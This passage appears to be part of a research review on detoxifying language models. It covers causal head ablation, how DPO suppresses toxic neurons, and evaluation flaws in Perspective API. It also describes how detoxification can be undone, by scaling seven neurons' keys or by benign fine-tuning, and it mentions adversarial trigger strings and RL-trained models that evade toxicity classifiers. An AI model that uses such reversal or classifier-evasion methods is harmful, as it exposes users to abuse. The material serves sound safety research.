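On ToxiGen, toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan text increased to 10%, then began to rise again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. Besides being more toxic than C4, 4chan text is conversational and full of slang, and it was added to the clean text rather than replacing part of it. A comparison with a model given the same amount of polite forum text would have shown how much of the benefit comes from the abuse itself.

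Still, although filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data produces a less toxic base model, the results suggest that it may also remove the knowledge that lets a description or an instruction steer the model. The OPT report and the SLUNG experiments support this, since models trained on more abusive text were better at recognising it. Keeping the toxic text is only worthwhile if the instruction or steering is always applied. Anyone who can download the weights can leave it out, and then has a more toxic model than filtering would have produced.

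### Reading toxicity and producing it

A probe shows where a model holds information about toxicity, but the model may not use that information when it writes. *CausalDetox* tries to find the attention heads that actually produce toxic text. Wang and colleagues rank heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). If Z is a yes-or-no feature of a head's output and Y is whether the text is toxic, this is

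$$\mathrm{PNS}=P\big(Y(Z{=}1)=1\ \text{and}\ Y(Z{=}0)=0\big)$$

It is the chance that the text would be toxic with the feature and harmless without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so they estimate a lower bound. They fit a linear model that predicts toxicity from the head's output and a summary of what the heads have in common, such as topic and style. The estimate still relies on correlations, and they do not claim that it fully identifies causes.

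Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test by switching off some of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 attention heads, choosing those ranked highest by either PNS or probe accuracy. The table gives average toxicity on ToxiGen, with perplexity in brackets.

| Heads switched off | Ranked by PNS | Ranked by probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 (13.0) | 0.250 (13.0) |
| 12 | 0.225 (14.0) | 0.258 (17.9) |
| 36 | 0.209 (16.1) | 0.239 (30.5) |

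Removing the 36 attention heads from which a probe could best detect toxicity reduced the model's toxicity by only 4% and more than doubled its perplexity. Removing the 36 heads with the highest PNS reduced toxicity by 16% and raised perplexity less. High probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which heads make a model toxic. But most of the toxicity remained in both cases, so much of it must come from elsewhere in the network.

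The choice of heads also mattered for steering. With the same steering directions, steering 36 heads reduced toxicity by 2% when the heads were chosen at random, 18% when they were chosen by probe and 31% when they were chosen by PNS. Toxification reversal makes a similar choice without labels by giving more weight to heads that respond differently to its two prefixes. It depends mostly on the upper-middle layers. The experiments used different models, so they do not show whether the two methods favour the same heads.

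As a control, Wang and colleagues shuffled the non-toxic partners of the toxic sentences before averaging the differences between them, and steering no longer helped. But under their published formula, shuffling cannot change the result, because the average difference equals the non-toxic average minus the toxic average however the sentences are paired. The actual procedure must have differed from the formula, which makes the control hard to interpret.

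Vicuna-13B wrote the sentence pairs for two of the three datasets, after being instructed to paraphrase each sentence politely or toxically. This is rung 4 of the ladder, so researchers can sometimes study a model's internals without human labels on each text.

### How DPO bypasses toxicity

Besides attention heads, each layer of a language model has an MLP block, which in GPT-2 medium contains 4,096 neurons. Each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v. If x is the model's current internal vector, the block adds

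$$\sum_i\sigma(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

to it. The key determines how strongly the neuron fires, and the value is what the neuron then contributes. The function σ turns negative inputs into values near zero.

Lee and colleagues collected 128 value vectors in GPT-2 medium that point in nearly the same direction as their toxicity probe. They compared these with word vectors to see which words each one promotes. One promotes obscenities, and another promotes words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting just one of the 128 vectors in the last layer reduced average toxicity from 0.45 to 0.31.

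They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation as usual, and PPLM, guided by the probe, generated the toxic one. Average toxicity fell to 0.21. This training relied on toxicity labels, because the probe was trained on labelled comments.

DPO barely changed the toxic value vectors. Their cosine similarity to the originals stayed above 0.99, as it did for all the model's other parameters. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in x, which then matched the toxic neurons' keys less well, so those neurons fired less.

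To restore the behaviour, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of only seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity went back up to 0.46, and perplexity stayed at 23.3. Scaling the keys amplifies neurons that still fire weakly. If DPO had reduced k · x from 20 to 2, for example, scaling would return it to 20. Their explanation, that larger keys widen the region in which the neurons fire, isn't quite right by the formula, since 10k · x is positive exactly when k · x is. They do not report what the same scaling does to the untreated model, so some of the increase may not come from undoing DPO.

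The follow-up by Yang and colleagues found that these neurons explain only a small part of what DPO does. Setting the 256 most toxic neurons in the untreated models to their post-DPO activity levels produced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% or less in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. DPO makes small changes throughout the network. After it, just over half of all neurons push less towards toxicity, and the rest push slightly more. Copying only the changes that reduced the push towards toxicity lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did, or more.

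Both studies imply that labelled training can make toxic output rare without removing the ability to produce it. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove that ability. The method trains a small network to classify each token, from the language model's internal vectors, as part of a toxic or a harmless continuation, and trains the language model to make that classification fail. A second training term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original ones. In GPT-2 small, toxicity on the toxic half of the paired data was 0.10, compared with 0.15 for DPO, and attempts to restore the toxic behaviour were generally less successful than with the other methods tested.

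Sepahvand and colleagues push toxic and harmless vectors together, while the contrastive perplexity plot suggests that Klein and Nabi's training moves them apart. Both methods reduce toxic output, so clear separation doesn't measure how well a model has been detoxified. It may better indicate how easily someone could steer the model. If so, erasing the difference would leave self-debiasing with a weaker signal to use.

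None of these three studies repeats the analysis on a model detoxified without labels. The result would probably be similar for SRD because it also trains with DPO, which works the same way regardless of who wrote the preference pairs. Contrastive perplexity uses a different loss, with no term that keeps the model close to the original, so its changes might be larger or more concentrated. No experiment is needed for self-debiasing and toxification reversal, because they don't change the weights and switching them off restores the original model.

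### Finding the direction with fewer labels

Yang and colleagues also replaced their probe with a list of ten words. They averaged the vectors of five swear words and subtracted the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". During generation, they weakened contributions from neurons that push towards this direction by 1%, and strengthened contributions that push away from it by the same amount. Applied to 60% of the neurons, this gave the following average toxicity on the challenging prompts, as scored by Detoxify:

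| Model | Untreated | DPO | Ten words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

Using ten words reduced toxicity about as well as DPO with thousands of training pairs, but the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the real text less closely than after DPO. A person chose each word for its toxicity or politeness, so the method still relies on a very small amount of hidden labelling. A direction built from swear words may also do little to reduce abuse that contains no swearing.

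*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProFS, a method that reduces the need to know which text in a pair is toxic. ProFS takes pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts and computes the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two texts in each pair. It then finds the main directions along which these differences lie and removes them from the MLP weights.

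Suppose a toxic sentence has the vector (3, 2) and its non-toxic partner has (1, 2). The difference is (2, 0), or (−2, 0) if someone swaps their labels. Both lie on the same line, so ProFS would delete the same direction in either case. This helps explain why Uppaal and colleagues found the method more robust than DPO to wrong labels. Wrong labels can still affect the result, because an earlier step uses the average of the non-toxic texts to avoid damaging common words.

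ProFS still needs text pairs that differ mainly in toxicity, and someone has to decide how many directions to delete. In GPT-2, the first two directions corresponded to obscenities and insults, but the third and fourth corresponded to subjects such as news and politics. Deleting all four would have removed some of the model's ability to write about those subjects.

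## Human ratings, audits and stress tests

Almost every result so far depends on a classifier's scores. A detoxified model could score well and still insult people in ways the classifier misses, or avoid harmless subjects that the classifier scores as toxic. Researchers have looked for these problems by asking people to rate the output, testing how models handle minority dialects, and trying to make detoxified models produce toxic text again.

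### Do readers agree with the classifier?

Schick and colleagues took 100 of the challenging prompts, had GPT-2 XL continue them with and without self-debiasing at its strongest setting, and asked three crowdworkers to rate each continuation. The table gives the percentage of continuations with each attribute.

| Attribute | Perspective API, before | Perspective API, after | Raters, before | Raters, after |
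|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 69.0 | 31.0 | 39.0 | 19.7 |
| Threats | 16.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Identity attacks | 26.0 | 10.0 | 19.3 | 9.0 |
| Average, six attributes | 43.8 | 19.7 | 25.2 | 12.7 |

Self-debiasing produced a relative reduction in toxicity of 55% according to Perspective API and 50% according to the raters, although Perspective API found far more toxicity overall. This is good evidence that self-debiasing makes text less toxic to readers as well as to a classifier. The absolute rates are less reliable. In one published example, Perspective API gave a toxicity score of 0.79 to instructions for putting a semen sample in a glass tube.

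The raters agreed only moderately. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

They also rated 87.0% of the self-debiased continuations as fluent, compared with 83.3% of the ordinary ones, even though self-debiasing had raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by about a fifth. The difference is 11 ratings out of 300, so it could be chance, but there is no sign that readers found the self-debiased text less fluent. Perplexity on an encyclopaedia may be a weak measure of the quality of a 20-token continuation.

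The ratings for toxification reversal are weaker evidence. On toxicity, the graduate students preferred it to DExperts in 18.8% of judgements and preferred DExperts in 9.4%, and kappa across all the comparisons in the study was 0.244. The percentages match 22 and 11 judgements out of 117, although three people rating 50 pairs should have produced 150. If the students had no preference and every judgement were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. Judgements of the same pair are not independent, so chance is an even more plausible explanation.

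The students' preference for toxification reversal was clearer against DAPT (26.8% to 9.8%) and self-debiasing (25.6% to 10.1%). They also found its output more coherent than self-debiasing's, by 52.7% to 18.6%.

### When a method and its judge make the same mistakes

Leong and colleagues suspect that the automatic scores in the same study understate the toxicity of text from DExperts and GeDi, because these methods share patterns with the classifier. When they checked outputs by hand, they found that the classifier was more likely to miss toxic text from these two methods. They give no figures for this in the main text.

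Suppose 20 of a model's 100 outputs are toxic, and the classifier catches 15 of them. A method that has learned to avoid exactly what the classifier catches removes those 15. Measured toxicity falls to zero, but five toxic outputs remain, so the real reduction is 75%. Another method might remove half of the toxic outputs, whether or not the classifier would catch them, so its measured and real reductions are both about 50%. The first method is better in this example, but the measurements exaggerate its lead because it misses the same outputs as the classifier.

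Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API and found the same circularity across the field. Researchers often used the classifier's scores as training labels, then graded the resulting models with the same classifier. The review lists DExperts as an example, but the overlap there is less direct because people labelled the comments it learned from. Models can also be deliberately trained to evade classifiers. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that used reinforcement learning to make language models write implicit abuse that standard classifiers missed.

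Self-debiasing takes its descriptions from Perspective API's definitions, so it is not fully independent of the classifier either. But the human ratings suggest that this overlap inflated its results only slightly. Nobody has made the same check for self-detoxification, whose developers did not use human evaluation because they wanted to avoid exposing people to highly toxic text.

False alarms matter more as a model improves, because they make up a larger share of the outputs a toxicity classifier flags. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 outputs are toxic, it flags 900 toxic outputs and 180 harmless ones, so 17% of its flags are false alarms. If detoxification leaves only 50 toxic outputs in 10,000, it flags 45 toxic outputs and 199 harmless ones, so 82% of its flags are false alarms.

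In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested methods that rely on toxicity labels on a DeepMind model with 1.4 billion parameters: filtering the training text, filtering the output, PPLM, and combinations of these. Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity overall. But after strong detoxification, they judged most of the outputs that Perspective API scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

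Welbl and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual test, which cuts off every continuation after 20 tokens. This can split a word and leave a fragment that happens to be an obscenity. Longer texts that end with a complete sentence avoid this problem, and human and automatic ratings agreed better on longer texts.

### Effects on minority groups and dialects

If a classifier treats the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, a model detoxified with it can learn to avoid the word. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one that developed self-detoxification, tested for this problem in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied four methods that rely on labelled data (DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and an output filter) to GPT-2 medium, and measured the perplexity of the first three on harmless tweets. Some were in African-American English, some expressed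 the same content in what they call White-Aligned English, and others mentioned minority identities.

PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the tweets in White-Aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Untreated GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. With GeDi at the strongest setting tested, it was almost 400 times as high.

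Crowdworkers saw a similar effect when they compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from ordinary GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods made the output less toxic, but topic, fluency and style suffered more when the prompt was in African-American English, and the models were especially likely to change the subject.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the problem to two biases in labelled data. The first is annotation bias, which arises because annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. The second is sampling bias. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so words for those groups appear unusually often in toxic text. A model trained on such data learns to avoid the dialect and the identity words along with the abuse.

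An unlabelled method should escape annotation bias, but not necessarily sampling bias. Xu and colleagues measured how often self-detoxification mentions minority groups, using the word list from the earlier study. The rates are percentages:

| Prompts | GPT-2 Large | Self-detoxification | PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.000 |
| Toxic | 0.151 | 0.082 | 0.048 |

On toxic prompts, self-detoxification, which uses no labelled toxicity data, reduced average toxicity by 47% and mentions by 46%. PPLM reduced toxicity by only 6% and mentions by 68%. PPLM's output was very repetitive in this experiment, which may be why it covered so few subjects.

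These rates are hard to interpret. The paper describes them as shares of outputs, but if they came from 5,000 outputs, the number used in its main tests, each would be a multiple of 0.02%, and none of the non-zero rates is. They may be shares of words, or come from a different number of outputs. If there were about 5,000 outputs, mentions after toxic prompts would have fallen from about eight to four. A drop is not always a loss, since some of the mentions that disappeared after toxic prompts were probably insults.

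Sampling bias probably explains part of the result. The toxic GPT-2 learned from continuations of toxic prompts, and if many of those texts attacked minorities, it would give the names of those groups a high probability. Self-detoxification would then make those names less likely in any context. Annotation bias may also have contributed, because Perspective API's scores determined which prompts were used.

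Methods that steer by description could have the same weakness. One self-debiasing prefix describes the text that follows as hateful language that targets people for their identity. After this prefix, a model may assign a higher probability to the name of a minority whether or not an insult follows, and self-debiasing would then suppress the name. Repeating the dialect and identity tests with self-debiasing and toxification reversal would show how much labels contribute to the problem.

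A biased classifier can also make a dialect seem to provoke more toxicity than it does. Welbl and colleagues used tweets in African-American English and White-Aligned English as prompts. By Perspective API's scores, the untreated model's toxicity probability was 72% after the African-American English tweets and 59% after the White-Aligned English ones. Human raters gave the continuations almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

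### Nonsense strings that provoke abuse

Ten adversarial triggers, nonsense strings that make GPT-2 write racist text, led to 318 toxic passages out of 500. PPLM and self-detoxification each cut that number to 23. With self-detoxification, every trigger still led to between one and four toxic passages.

Different judges seem to have counted the toxic passages, so the matching totals do not show that the two methods are equally good. Dathathri and colleagues had four volunteers label the passages from GPT-2 and PPLM as toxic or not. Xu and colleagues did not use human raters for their own passages. They say they used the same "discriminator" as the earlier study, which appears to mean PPLM's toxicity classifier. If that classifier is stricter or more lenient than the volunteers, either method could be the better one. Still, a change of judge would not easily explain a fall as large as 318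 to 23.

The test is also weak evidence of how the method would fare against a determined attacker. The search for triggers targeted ordinary GPT-2, and a string tuned to one model may stop working after almost any change to that model's word probabilities. Self-detoxification changes them drastically because it ignores the original model's preferences among the top candidates. A harder test would search for new triggers against the detoxified model.

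### Implicit hate and stereotypes

Perspective API systematically misses abuse that takes background knowledge to recognise, according to the audits that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed. A method could therefore score well on Perspective API even if it only makes prejudiced text more polite, as HSPD sometimes did.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) measures implicit toxicity in Pythia-1B's responses to prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. It uses a different classifier, which its developers had fine-tuned on ToxiGen.

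| Method | Toxicity probability (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3 |
| Word filter | 45.5 |
| Toxicity filter | 41.0 |
| DPO | 40.6 |
| RAD | 27.8 |
| IF-Guide | 23.0 |

IF-Guide uses influence functions, which estimate how particular training examples affect a model's behaviour. Both IF-Guide and RAD more than halved the measured toxicity, so the best labelled methods seem to reduce more than swearing. But even a word filter had a noticeable effect, which suggests this classifier also reacts to openly offensive words. The table includes no unlabelled method. The closest evidence for one is SRD's large improvement on ToxiGen prompts, as measured by Perspective API.

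Schick and colleagues tested self-debiasing on stereotypes without using a toxicity classifier. They used CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences that are nearly identical except that one is more stereotyping. A model with no preference for stereotypes would assign a higher probability to the more stereotyping sentence in 50% of pairs. The study covered three models that fill in missing words instead of continuing a text. Self-debiasing lowered this share from 65.5% to 58.8% in RoBERTa, and by three to four percentage points in two versions of BERT.

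RoBERTa showed the strongest stereotypes at first and also improved the most. Schick and colleagues think that training on more biased text had made it better at detecting bias, an explanation that fits the later experiments with 4chan data.

For sexual orientation, however, all three models became more biased towards stereotypes. In the smaller BERT, the figure rose from 67.9% to 77.4%. Schick and colleagues suggest that the test is a poor fit for their method because both sentences in a pair can be prejudiced. In one pair, the first sentence says that gay men can't be trusted and the second says the same of straight men. A description of discrimination by sexual orientation fits both, so it gives the method no basis for favouring either one.

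Systems that rewrite toxic sentences have similar trouble with implicit abuse. *Text Detoxification* (2025) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning to avoid needing much annotated data. Its developers say it handles implicit toxicity poorly, mainly because its training data contained no implicit examples, and that even human annotators sometimes miss such toxicity. Reducing the number of labels does not solve this problem, because the training data must still include examples of implicit abuse.

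### Other languages

Researchers first developed unlabelled methods partly because labelled data is scarce outside English. But the main tests of self-debiasing, self-detoxification and toxification reversal all used English text, so nobody yet knows whether these methods work in languages with little labelled data.

Toxicity is also difficult to measure in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective API gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97. With the usual threshold of 0.5, a Hindi model that used the word constantly would count as harmless before any detoxification. In contrast, Perspective API rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

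A developer can apply self-debiasing in a new language without labels if the model connects a description of the unwanted behaviour, written in that language, with the behaviour itself. But evaluating the result still requires labels, either from people who can recognise abuse in the language or from a classifier trained on their judgements.

*ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) describes a competition entry that guides a rewriting model with lists of toxic words. The system reliably replaced open slurs in Russian and removed swear words in English, but often failed on sarcasm and subtle stereotypes. Sometimes it changed a word but kept the harassment. For example, in a demand to know the size of someone's breasts, it only replaced the slang term with the polite one.

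### Does toxicity return after harmless fine-tuning?

Developers often download a model and fine-tune it for their own purposes. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested whether this undoes earlier detoxification. They took instruction-tuned models from Google, Meta and Microsoft and fine-tuned them with LoRA for only one pass through Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no toxic content added on purpose.

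Each model then continued 2,400 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were chosen at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 were among that dataset's most toxic prompts, and 400 concerned race, gender, age or religion. A hate speech classifier scored the output. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations for the four models with a published base version.

| Model | Base version | After the developer's training | After Dolly |
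|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |

Fine-tuning on harmless data reversed almost all of the reduction in toxicity in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Gemma-2B became more toxic than its base version. Toxicity also rose in two Microsoft models, from 3.5% to 6.6% in Phi-3 and from 3.9% to 6.4% in Phi-3.5. Only Llama-2-7B did not get worse, and it had earlier improved less than the Gemma models.

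The toxicity of models that other people had fine-tuned and shared online was hard to predict from their stated purpose. An uncensored version of Llama-2-7B produced toxic text for 10% of the prompts, but a version of Gemma-2-2B with a similar purpose did so for only 0.8%.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found a related effect with 440 harmful requests. Fine-tuning on either of two harmless datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, made both Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B comply much more often. Among the answers that complied with requests to write hate speech, Mistral-7B's became more toxic after fine-tuning on Dolly, while the toxicity of Llama-3.2-1B's hardly changed. Complying with harmful requests and writing toxic text are therefore partly separate problems.

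They then had the Llama model answer the questions from the two datasets and fine-tuned it on its own answers. The result was much less harmful than the versions trained on human answers, and after one pass through the Dolly questions it was slightly safer than before fine-tuning. So most of the damage seems to come from unfamiliar text rather than from the process of fine-tuning.

This may help explain why *UniDetox* made the chat version of LLaMA2-7B more toxic, since that model trained on text from GPT-2 XL. Methods that use a model's own text, such as SGEAT and SRD, should be less likely to cause this damage, but their effects might not survive someone else's fine-tuning. Neither Hawkins and colleagues nor Fraser and colleagues tested a model detoxified without labels. However, SRD trains with DPO, and Lee and colleagues undid DPO's effect by adjusting seven neurons.

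Self-debiasing and toxification reversal have an advantage after fine-tuning. They act during text generation, so a developer can apply them again, though their strength may need adjusting.

Fraser and colleagues also repeated each fine-tuning run with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% with the same data and settings. Differences of a few points between detoxification methods therefore mean little when each method has been run only once.

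### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API closes at the end of December 2026, and research groups without access can no longer request it, because Jigsaw accepted requests for access and higher quotas only until February. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. It offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

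The scores changed over time even before the shutdown. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, and about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic. The most toxic of the dataset's four ranges shrank from 25,000 sentences to 5,228.

Such changes can alter the ranking of models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a widely used benchmark that had been running for only about six months, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place for its share of toxic output. They also rescored several detoxification methods. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a method from 2022, fell from 0.33 to 0.24, although its outputs had not changed. Relative to the other methods, UDDIA now looked worse than its developers had reported, and DAPT looked better.

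Mixing old and new scores causes a further error. Many studies score new outputs by the newer standard but divide the prompts into toxic and non-toxic by their 2020 scores. Many of the "toxic" prompts are mild by the newer standard, so the models appear less toxic on them than they would on prompts that still count as toxic.

Long texts are another problem. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit its documentation did not mention. Outputs in the self-detoxification study could be 200 tokens long, or roughly 800 characters. If the limit already applied then, the toxicity scores did not cover the last part of many stories.

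Pozzobon and colleagues advised researchers to rescore all published outputs whenever they compare a new method with older ones, but the shutdown of Perspective API makes this impossible. Hartmann and colleagues have released the API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which preserves a fixed record for comparison. However, the archive has no scores for the output of new models, so researchers cannot use it to compare new methods with older ones.

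The available replacements also have problems. Detoxify, the open classifier that several of these studies used, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it reflects much of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it classifies profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intention. Newer models such as Llama Guard take a written policy as part of their input, so two studies can use the same model with different definitions of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or fixed versions of open classifiers.

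Researchers can still test whether a published method works by generating new outputs from both the untreated and the detoxified model and scoring both sets with the same fixed classifier. This would reproduce the comparison but not the original numbers. They can also repeat the selection of toxic prompts used for self-detoxification, because the RealToxicityPrompts dataset includes the 2020 scores.
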